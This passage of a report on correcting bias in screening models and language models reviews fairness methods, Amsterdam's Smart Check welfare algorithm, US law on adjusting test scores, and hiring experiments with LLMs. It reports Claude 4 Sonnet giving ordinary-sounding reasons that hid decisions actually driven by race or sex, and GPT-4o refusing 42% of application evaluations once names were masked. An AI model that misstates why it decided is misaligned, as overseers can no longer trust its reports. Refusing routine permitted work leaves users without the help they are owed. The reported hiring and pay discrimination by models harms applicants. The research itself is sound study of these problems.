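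The third option is to leave the model unchanged and give each group its own cut-off. The developer sets aside part of the records, applies the normal cut-off to group A and notes the share that passes. The developer then ranks group B by score and finds the cut-off that would pass the same share. In the example, that is the score of the 500th person in group B, or of the 400th if the employer wants only to reach a ratio of 0.8. The same approach can equalise the share of suited applicants who pass, if the developer knows which applicants were suited.

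Group-specific cut-offs require knowing each new applicant's group at the time of the decision, so they don't work for people who decline to state it. They also tend to improve the chosen fairness measure while worsening others. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this procedure with MirrorFair, a leading method that combines the predictions of two models, on 32 tasks such as predicting income or credit risk. The cut-offs produced a smaller gap in selection rates than MirrorFair in 19 tasks and a larger one in 4. But in 21 tasks they produced a larger gap in the share of qualified people selected, and in 24 they were less accurate.

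### Levelling down

The employer in the example can reach an impact ratio of 0.8 in several ways.

| Change | Group A invited | Group B invited | Impact ratio | Total invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 360 | 0.72 | 860 |
| Invite 40 more from group B | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 900 |
| Invite 50 fewer from group A | 450 | 360 | 0.80 | 810 |
| Move 23 invitations from A to B | 477 | 383 | 0.80 | 860 |

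An employer can satisfy the four-fifths rule by inviting 50 fewer people from group A, but this is levelling down, which closes a gap by making some people worse off without helping anyone else. It is also the cheapest option for an employer who pays for interviews. Moving 23 invitations from group A to group B also harms some members of group A, but an employer with a fixed number of interviews has no other way to invite more people from group B.

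Levelling down does more harm in medicine. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, reclassifying more of them would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, which misses more of their cancers without helping any Black patients.

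A developer may level down without intending to, because standard methods select the most accurate model that meets the fairness requirement. Changing a model's decision reduces expected accuracy least when its prediction is least certain. Rejecting someone with a 52% chance of being suited, or inviting someone with a 48% chance, reduces it very little. Inviting someone with a 40% chance reduces it five times as much. A procedure that maximises accuracy will therefore reject some borderline people from the favoured group and invite some from the disadvantaged group, rather than raise the disadvantaged group's invitation rate to match the favoured group's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They add that developers usually report only the gap between groups, so a reader can't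 tell which group's rate changed.

Chen and colleagues applied eight correction methods to the 32 tasks, giving 256 combinations. The favoured group's selection rate fell significantly in 133 of them and rose in 19. The disadvantaged group's rate rose in 164 and fell in 8. Reweighting lowered the favoured group's average rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the disadvantaged group's from 34.8% to 38.5%. This is closer to moving invitations from one group to the other than to pure levelling down, and unlike the image methods, it helped the disadvantaged group.

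To rule out levelling down, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. An employer might require the screener to invite at least 80% of the suitable applicants in each group. A tool that invited 90% in one group and 75% in the other would then have to invite more from the second, and inviting fewer from the first would not help it meet the requirement. Chen and colleagues tested a related idea by applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group. That group did as well as before, and the overall selection rate rose by 3.3 percentage points over the uncorrected model, compared with 2.3 points when they applied the method to everyone. Yet the gap in selection rates was significantly larger in 16 of the 32 tasks, so a developer judged only by the gap would apply the method to everyone, which takes more away from the favoured group. Both ideas require a few extra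 places, which an employer with forty posts may not have.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's work on Smart Check, a welfare algorithm it abandoned in 2023, is the best-documented attempt to correct a model before and during live use. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the algorithm based on code, documents and results that the city gave them. Lighthouse Reports also published its method, which is the source of most of the figures below.

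The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. An internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the investigation's main article, which the Pulitzer Center republished. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. An application with a risk score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

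The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The first model treated Dutch citizens worse by another measure, since 39.6% of the flags against them were wrong, compared with 33.3% of the flags against others. The city rejected this measure because it reflects the efficiency of the flags more than who bears the burden of wrongful investigations.

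The city also tested its caseworkers, which few deployers do. Their errors ran the other way, falling more often on women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. The model then wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it also seemed about 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

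In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model in a live pilot. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and barely improved the chance that an investigation would find anything.

Lighthouse Reports can explain the excess of flags better than the reversed bias. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the cut-off was probably too low for the real population and could easily have been raised. The reversal may have come from differences between the old cases and the new applicants, and chance may have contributed. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, the z-score would be about 1.8, just below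 the usual threshold for significance.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot with so much bias. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a review by the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the team wanted another twelve months to refine the model.

Amsterdam clearly had a reason to remove the bias and made a serious attempt, so the case is good evidence that motivation is not enough. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have succeeded, because the city corrected only for nationality, although its first test had also shown a gap between men and women. Its labels came from past investigations and, as the city admitted, were open to subjective interpretation, which reweighting does not fix. When the city stopped, it returned to caseworkers whose bias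 it had measured but not corrected. It promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

### Correcting one trait at the expense of another

Reweighting by nationality also made Smart Check worse for parents. The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the correction widened the gap. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

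A correction for one trait can change which members of a group get through, and so reduce a subgroup's share of them. Suppose a screener invites 360 women, 60 of them Black, and the employer has it invite 40 more. If the 40 women just below the cut-off are all white, the number of Black women stays at 60 and their share of the invited women falls from 16.7% to 15%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this kind of result the debiasing paradox. Its example is a gender correction that compensates for the burden of childcare, which may leave out men who carry that burden.

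Correcting a model for each trait separately can still leave it biased against people with particular combinations of traits. Suppose four groups of equal size apply, and a tool invites 60% of white men and Black women but only 40% of white women and Black men. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, yet white women and Black men are at a clear disadvantage. *Fair Enough?* (2023) uses the established name for this, fairness gerrymandering. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned the city before the pilot that a model corrected for migration background could still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes.

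A developer can also correct for combinations of traits. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) corrected models for sex and then checked for bias by race, and the reverse. Its proposed method had the smallest harmful side effect on the trait left out, and when it took both traits into account, it cut the largest gap in selection rates between combined groups by 50.3%. When Chen and colleagues corrected for two traits at once, the selection rate of the least favoured of the four combined groups rose in 57 of 84 cases and fell in only 4. The rate for the second most favoured group rose in 23 cases and fell in 25, so people in that group could not count on a benefit. Adding traits also makes the groups smaller. Five traits with two values each make 32 groups, and Amsterdam's 3,400 cases would have averaged about 106 per group, with far fewer in the rarest combinations.

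### What correction costs in accuracy

Developers often object that a fairer model will be less accurate. Recent tests give very different estimates of the loss.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adapted a large pre-trained model for data in tables and averaged the results over 12 tasks. Compared with a leading uncorrected model, the mildest fairness setting narrowed the gap in selection rates by 46% and reduced accuracy by 5.0%. The strictest narrowed the gap by 89% and reduced accuracy by 10.7%. *BiasGuard* (2025) reported far smaller losses. Accuracy fell by 0.63% with a method that adjusts cut-offs, by 0.21% with one that changes only uncertain decisions, and by 0.09% with the paper's own method, which also reduced the gap in error rates by 31%. For the employer with 2,000 applicants, a 0.63% loss is at most about 13 more wrong decisions.

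Much of the difference seems to come from how much fairness the researchers asked for. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) required four measures, including selection rates and precision, to each differ by no more than 0.05 between groups at the same time. The method had to change only about 6% of decisions in the COMPAS data and 3% in a set of income data. But even the best possible method lost some accuracy, as expected when the measures conflict.

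Reducing bias sometimes involves no loss of accuracy. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods for models that interpret images. No method was best on every dataset, and a carefully tuned ordinary model often matched those trained with bias-reduction methods. Randomly altering the training images, a common technique not designed to reduce bias, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. Penalties in the training objective had the largest trade-off between the two. A developer who hasn't tuned the original model properly may therefore be able to reduce bias without losing accuracy.

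A more basic objection is that the tests may measure accuracy against the wrong answers. The biased managers in the earlier example rated only 30 of 100 women as good when 40 were. A corrected model that identified all 40 would score 90% against the managers' ratings, while a model that copied those ratings would score 100%.

Researchers can test this where they have both biased and unbiased labels for the same people. *ABCFair* (2024) used school performance data of this kind to test models trained on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against biased labels but more accurate when tested against unbiased ones. Methods that looked best in the usual test, against biased labels, did worse against unbiased labels, so developers who rely on ordinary benchmarks may pick the wrong method.

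This is strong evidence about one dataset, and few others have two sets of labels. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that there is always an ideal dataset on which the best accuracy and the best fairness go together. But it does not prove that this ideal matches the facts in a given case. If fewer members of one group actually hold a licence that the job requires, equal selection rates will reduce accuracy however good the labels are. A developer who cites the trade-off should be able to say how large it is, under which fairness standard, and why the labels deserve trust.

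### The American ban on adjusting scores by group

The simplest correction in the worked example, a lower cut-off for group B, is illegal for employment tests in the United States if the groups are races or sexes. The U.S. Code (2011) forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This provision does not mention age or disability. A résumé screener's score would probably count as a test result.

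In 1981 the US Employment Service, which referred people to employers, began to report each applicant's aptitude score as a percentile within the applicant's own ethnic group. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) recounts that the agency did this without public debate. A Black applicant who outscored 80% of Black test-takers and a white applicant who outscored 80% of white test-takers got the same result, even if their original scores differed. The practice became known as race-norming. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) describes it as possibly the best way to equalise selection rates between groups, because it keeps the ranking within each group. The Justice Department challenged the programme in 1986, and Congress responded to the practice by banning it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

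The ban applies even where treating groups differently would make a test more accurate. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, imagines a city whose written exam predicts success only for white candidates and whose field test predicts it only for non-white candidates. Weighting the two tests differently for each group would improve predictions for everyone, but it would break the law. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) argues that lenders who set different credit-score cut-offs by race would similarly violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

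The law has also held employers responsible for large disparities. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) notes that the Supreme Court read this liability into the Civil Rights Act in 1971 and that Congress acquiesced when it amended the Act in 1991. The 1991 amendments also ruled out the most direct way to close these gaps, which puts employers in an awkward position.

Corrections that treat every applicant alike are more likely to be lawful. Reweighting and constrained training use group membership to build the model, but the finished model applies the same formula and cut-off to everyone. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* suggests that such methods can reduce disparities without treating individual applicants differently. Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that designers can take race into account in many ways, not all of which are discriminatory. An official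 who regards any attention to race as discrimination would disagree. The employer can also choose a better target, collect better labels or lower the cut-off for all applicants. Chen and colleagues' method of correcting only the disadvantaged group's results looks unlawful for race or sex in hiring, even though it leaves everyone else's results unchanged.

Removing proxies is another option, but it may not go far enough. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) used census-style income data to find decisions that depended on proxies for sex or race, and corrected all of them. The correction raised the impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449 for sex and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race, but both were still well below 0.8. The rest of the disparity came through education and hours worked, which the paper had classed as merit.

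A developer can also train many models and look for a less discriminatory algorithm. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains this legal concept, which refers to an alternative that serves the firm's goals equally well with less disparate impact. Such alternatives often exist because models with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes. For example, ten versions of the screener might all be 80% accurate while their impact ratios range from 0.70 to 0.83. The employer could use the version with the 0.83 ratio for every applicant without looking at anyone's group.

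Firms worry that a search for less discriminatory models would never end, since one more model might always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) provides a procedure for establishing that a firm has searched enough. Developers who complete such a search have some evidence that no equally accurate model would be much fairer, unlike those who train a single model and sell it.

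## Correcting language models

Reweighting records and adjusting cut-offs suit a model that does one job. Many employers now instead give résumés to a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can respond to almost any written request. Its developer doesn't know whether a customer will use it to screen applicants, suggest salaries or write references, so the developer has no single selection rate to equalise. The employer knows the task but usually uses the model over the internet and can't retrain it.

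### How post-training reduces open bias

Language models learn associations between groups and traits from the text they are trained on. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022) summarises studies of which words occur together in ordinary writing. African-American names appear near negative words more often than European-American names do. Words for women appear near family words more often, and near science words less often, than words for men do. Many of these patterns also appear in children's books and television, and a model that predicts text well will reproduce them.

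Developers then put the model through post-training, which is meant to make it helpful and stop it from giving unwanted answers. In one common method, the model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers train a second model on many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. They can also write principles and reward answers that follow them.

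Suppose a prompt asks whether women are worse at science than men. Raters will mostly prefer an answer that rejects the idea, and after enough comparisons the model stops agreeing with it. But probably nobody has rated the model on whether it matches "Julia" or "Ben" with "physics" in a list of words. Post-training works best on prompts that resemble the ones people rated, so the association between men and science can survive in other tasks. Researchers therefore distinguish explicit bias, which appears when they ask a model directly about groups, from implicit bias, which appears in the model's associations or choices when the question is less direct.

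The raters may add bias of their own. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that developers tried to make models safe by aligning them with human preferences but overlooked that humans have implicit biases too. (Lehr owns equity in a company that debiases machine-learning models, though it does not build language models.) *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues, on statistical grounds, that the people who give feedback are not a random sample of those the model will affect, and that they have habits such as agreeing too readily or favouring whichever option comes first.

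As with ratings from biased managers, collecting more feedback doesn't correct for the raters' bias, because the model only learns their preferences more faithfully. Rodemann and colleagues prefer to train models on stated principles, because people are better at writing sound rules than at following them. Someone still has to choose the principles, and principles about fairness conflict with one another.

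### What post-training did to Llama 3

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B from before and after post-training. Both had learned from the same text, so any difference between them came from post-training. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts based on psychological tests of racial stereotypes. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked the model to match the same words itself.

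| Type of prompt | Biased answers before post-training | Biased answers after post-training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training nearly eliminated agreement with the stereotypes, but it made the model more likely to match "black" with guilt, weapons and unpleasant words.

Sun and colleagues think this happened because the model stopped treating "black" and "white" as words about race. To check, they recorded the activations of a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, which are the numbers it computes as it processes each word. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the matching task into a question that asked whether a blanked-out word referred to race or colour. The copied activations pushed the answer very slightly towards race before post-training, but towards colour after it. On this account, post-training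 gives the model safeguards against racist answers, but they aren't triggered when the model processes "black" as a colour.

If the bias arises because the model doesn't treat "black" and "white" as racial terms, making it do so should reduce the bias. The researchers recorded activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them for the model's own activations during the matching task. This technique, called steering, reduced biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. It worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18 of 32. Further training on 431 examples that used the two words in a racial sense worked better. When the researchers restricted this training to the early layers, biased answers fell to 42.3%, and the model failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, up from 0.7%. Training all the layers raised that failure rate to 16.8%.

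If the model treats "black" as a colour, its answers may not reflect a view about Black people. The colour has negative associations in English, as in "blackmail" and "black mark". When Sun and colleagues added a prefix stating that the words were colours, the result hardly changed, at 93.6%. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it fell to 38.5%. That is below the neutral 50%, so the model leaned against the stereotype once the words clearly referred to people.

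Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That standard is reasonable for text that the public will read, but less useful for predicting how a model will treat job applicants, whose race usually shows in a name or a membership rather than in the word "black" alone. For hiring, the 38.5% figure is probably more relevant.

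The steering test is also weaker evidence for the account than it looks. Even after post-training, the 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The researchers therefore tested their explanation for rare open bias and common hidden bias on a model that did not show this pattern. The steered model also remained well above the neutral 50%, at 71.2%.

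### Associations in other models

Most research on implicit bias in language models uses a word association test designed by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues. The model gets a list of words, such as seven about careers and seven about family, and labels each one with a man's or a woman's name. The score is the share of career words that get the man's name, plus the share of family words that get the woman's name, minus 1. A model that gives the man's name to six of the seven career words and the woman's name to five of the seven family words scores 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum.

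In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave this test to models with and without reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering). The figures below are averages over fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
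| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. Reasoning did not weaken every association. Words such as "cause" and "restore" have neutral meanings but tend to appear near bad and good things respectively, and models linked them with bad and good words just as strongly when they reasoned. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that some developers taught in post-training. The stereotype about "dark" and "light" skin hardly changed, while the one that links Black people with guilt changed most. This fits Sun and colleagues' idea that safeguards work better when the words are plainly about people.

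Larger models often score higher on tests of implicit bias. On a test of medical stereotypes, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports scores of 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for a very small Qwen model. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when seven models were asked directly, but in an association test most of them tended to match negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender".

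However, a high score doesn't always indicate prejudice. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether models link Straattaal, a Dutch street language, with names common among people with a migration background. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87. Because Straattaal developed among young people of many ethnic backgrounds, part of that score may reflect accurate knowledge of who speaks it, and the test can't distinguish having that knowledge from using it against someone.

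### Seven tasks, seven answers

The amount of bias researchers find also depends on the task. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias, including caste, accent and political party. The seven tasks ranged from direct questions about which of two people should lead a committee to less obvious ones such as filling in a blank. The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, so 0.5 is neutral. All the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools and so has an interest in showing that models need more testing.

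According to the abstract, models "counter stereotypes on explicit probes but reproduce them on implicit ones". The results do not support this in general. In the decision task, the most explicit of the seven, models gave the stereotyped answer 98% of the time, compared with 81.5% in sentence completion, a less explicit test. For GPT-5.4-mini, the two figures were 100% and 57.4%, the reverse of the pattern in the abstract. Only the other explicit task, judging which of two statements is more plausible, was close to neutral on average, at 53.7%. Even this figure is doubtful, because the statement about the disadvantaged group always came first, so a model's tendency to pick the first or the second option would distort its score.

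Kumar and colleagues also leave refusals out of the score. In the decision task, models on average refused 16.1% of prompts and gave a stereotyped answer to about 82%. The refusals are evidence that post-training had some effect, but the models usually accepted the premise and chose an answer.

The result on refusals is more convincing. When the prompt described someone as "polluted" or "criminal", for example, and asked for the person's caste, models refused 8.7% of the time. With flattering descriptions such as "pure", they refused 1.0% of the time and typically chose Brahmin, the caste at the top of the traditional order. For race, they refused 13.6% of the time with negative descriptions and 3.4% with flattering ones. Developers seem to have trained models to avoid insulting disadvantaged groups, with less attention to praise reserved for privileged ones.

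Kumar and colleagues also suggest that developers work hardest on the kinds of bias that well-known tests cover. Caste bias, which has one published test, scored 0.73 on average, while racial bias, which has seven, scored 0.61. If they are right, some biases persist because nobody gave developers a reason to look for them. But the margins of error for caste and race overlap, and geographic bias, which also has one test, scored about the same as gender bias, which has eight.

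### Who benefits in hiring experiments

To test for bias in hiring, researchers can give a model two résumés that are identical except for the name and see whether its decision changes. This is closer to how an employer would use the model than matching words or filling in blanks is.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026, adapting the experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent made-up applications to large American companies. They created four pairs of profiles for each of about 6,000 real entry-level job adverts. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

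Only pairs that get different answers affect the gap. Out of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points.

None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these gaps could be due to chance given the number of models tested. The other four had no clear gap. Ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and the other two had no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap on either race or sex.

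These results are hard to reconcile with Marin-Llobet and colleagues' claims that models' biases have often worsened from one generation to the next and that training on human preferences helps to spread them. If post-training mainly passed on the prejudices of recruiters, later models should favour White and male applicants at least as much as GPT-3.5 did. Raters may instead have rewarded answers that looked fair to disadvantaged groups, which could lead a model to favour those groups. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training first overcorrected and then improved. However, they did not compare models before and after post-training, and their evidence from before 2024 comes from a single model.

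A gap in favour of Black or female applicants is still bias if identical résumés should get identical treatment. The gap seems to be a side effect that no employer chose, and its size varies from one model to the next, though some people might welcome it as a counterweight to human recruiters who favour white or male applicants.

### Telling a model not to discriminate

An employer that can't retrain a model can still tell it to ignore race and sex. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and found almost no bias when the prompt contained little else.

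They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Although the anti-bias instructions stayed in place, gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, always in favour of Black over White applicants and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the racial gap rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6% to 9% when the prompt described Meta, the owner of Facebook.

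Meta's careers page includes phrases about wanting people from all backgrounds, which could explain the direction of the gap. But when Karvonen and Marks removed all such phrases, the gap stayed about the same. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but it returned when the researchers added the instruction to accept only the top 10%.

The written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signals of race or sex changed. It never mentioned race or sex when explaining those decisions and gave ordinary-sounding reasons instead.

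*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar instruction in Japan, where women hold about 11% of managerial posts. The researchers converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one twelve male and twelve female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the applicants from 1 to 10, and women scored 0.162 points higher than men on average. The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the applicant's name and sex completely and not to infer sex from the name. Women still scored 0.137 points higher, and the small reduction could easily be due to chance. All five models favoured women under the instruction, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had shown no significant gap without it.

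A gap of 0.14 points on a ten-point scale is small, but it can decide who gets through when many applicants score near the cut-off. The researchers tested only one wording, so a different instruction might work better.

Removing the names inevitably eliminated nearly all of the gap, because the male and female versions of each résumé were then identical. But real résumés contain other clues. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges. Hiding names also caused an unexpected problem in the Japanese test, where GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications after software replaced the names with a placeholder.

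### Pay can go the other way

A model that favours women in hiring may still suggest paying them less. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models from around 2023 to rate applicants, decide whether to hire them and set their pay. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they usually rated women as better qualified. All but GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average, though the overall gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. Adding a statement about diversity and fairness, or asking the models for reasons, did not reliably reduce the bias, and asking for reasons made them up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

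Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a pay gap in the same direction. They created twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

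Part of this gap came from wording. The male versions described the applicant with words such as "technical lead", and the female versions used words such as "people manager". When the researchers varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns, the male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases they tested. The male name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in four of the eight, where they raised the estimate and accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. A model that estimates higher pay for a "technical lead" may be responding to the apparent job rather than the applicant's sex, although recommendation letters do tend to describe men and women in such different terms.

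The table below shows which groups the hiring experiments found favoured.

| Experiment | Decision | Race favoured | Sex favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Interview | White, by 2.1 points | Men, by 1.9 points |
| Gao and colleagues, models from 2024 to 2026 | Interview | Black, by up to 3.0 points, or no clear gap | Women, by up to 5.8 points, or no clear gap |
| Karvonen and Marks, realistic prompts | Interview | Black, by up to 12% | Women, usually by less |
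| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score from 1 to 10 | Not tested | Women, by 0.16 points |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Hiring | Not tested | Women |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Pay | Not tested | Men, in most models |
| Keita and colleagues | Pay | No consistent pattern | Men, by 1.0% to 2.8% |

The split may arise because a question about whom to interview resembles a test for discrimination, which post-training covers, while a question about salary looks like a request to estimate a fact. Women earn less than men on average, and a model that has learned this from its training text may offer them lower salaries. An employer that tested only the interview decision would miss the bias in salaries.

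### Editing a model's activations

Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise the information about race and sex inside the model, whereas instructions leave it there and rely on the model not to use it. Their method builds on the finding that models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of their activations. An activation is a long list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space. Moving the point along one particular direction makes the rest of the model process the text as more "male" or more "female". Their edit has four steps, all carried out at every layer.

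1. They ran made-up decision scenarios through the model, some about White people and some about Black people, and calculated the average activation for each group, r₁ and r₂.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by how much it normally varies. Scaled to a length of 1, this gives the race direction, u.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
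4. Whenever the model processed a new résumé, they moved each activation v along u until it reached the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the average activation for White applicants is 3 on the race direction and the average for Black applicants is 1, so the midpoint is 2. The edit moves an activation at 2.8 down by 0.8 and one at 1.3 up by 0.7. Both end at 2, so later steps receive the same value for both on this direction. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. The researchers did the same for sex. The edit applies one rule to all applicants and doesn't require knowing which group an applicant belongs to.

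In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, even though the researchers had found the direction using made-up scenarios rather than real résumés. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, three of the models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. A cruder edit, which moved activations to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

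Developers could remove most of the measured bias from these models with little downside, so they would have little basis for saying they can't. An employer can use the method only if it has access to the model's internals, as it does with open models. Customers of GPT or Claude would have to ask the developer to apply it. The tests covered only two races and two sexes, and most prompts lacked detailed job descriptions.

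Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making a model more aware of race, while Karvonen and Marks did it by making models less able to use race. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the matching task, a safeguard seems to activate only when the model recognises race. In the hiring task, the model already recognises race from the name or college, and this shifts its decision. Sun and colleagues' remedy could conceivably widen a hiring gap, but neither team tested its method on the other's task.

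### Whether association tests predict decisions

*Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues found that their association test predicted models' decisions. Apsel and Jones are more cautious and call for further work on how the scores relate to real outcomes.

The scores seem to be a poor guide to decisions about one applicant at a time. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had average association scores of 0.46 and 0.52 in the stereotyped direction, so one would expect both to favour White men. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, however, Llama favoured women and had no clear racial gap, while Gemini had no clear gender gap and, if anything, slightly favoured Black applicants.

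The associations may matter more when a model compares people directly. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap when it judged applicants separately. But in Kumar and colleagues' decision task, where it had to choose between two people labelled by group, every answer it gave matched the stereotype. That task gave the model little information besides the group labels, whereas a résumé contains plenty. Still, an employer that asks a model to rank applicants side by side shouldn't rely on a test in which the model judged them one by one.

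They may also matter when a person's group shows only indirectly. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe experiments in which models read the same content in African American English and Standard American English. Several widely used models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes. Subtle clues do not always harm the disadvantaged group, however, since the college experiment found the opposite effect.

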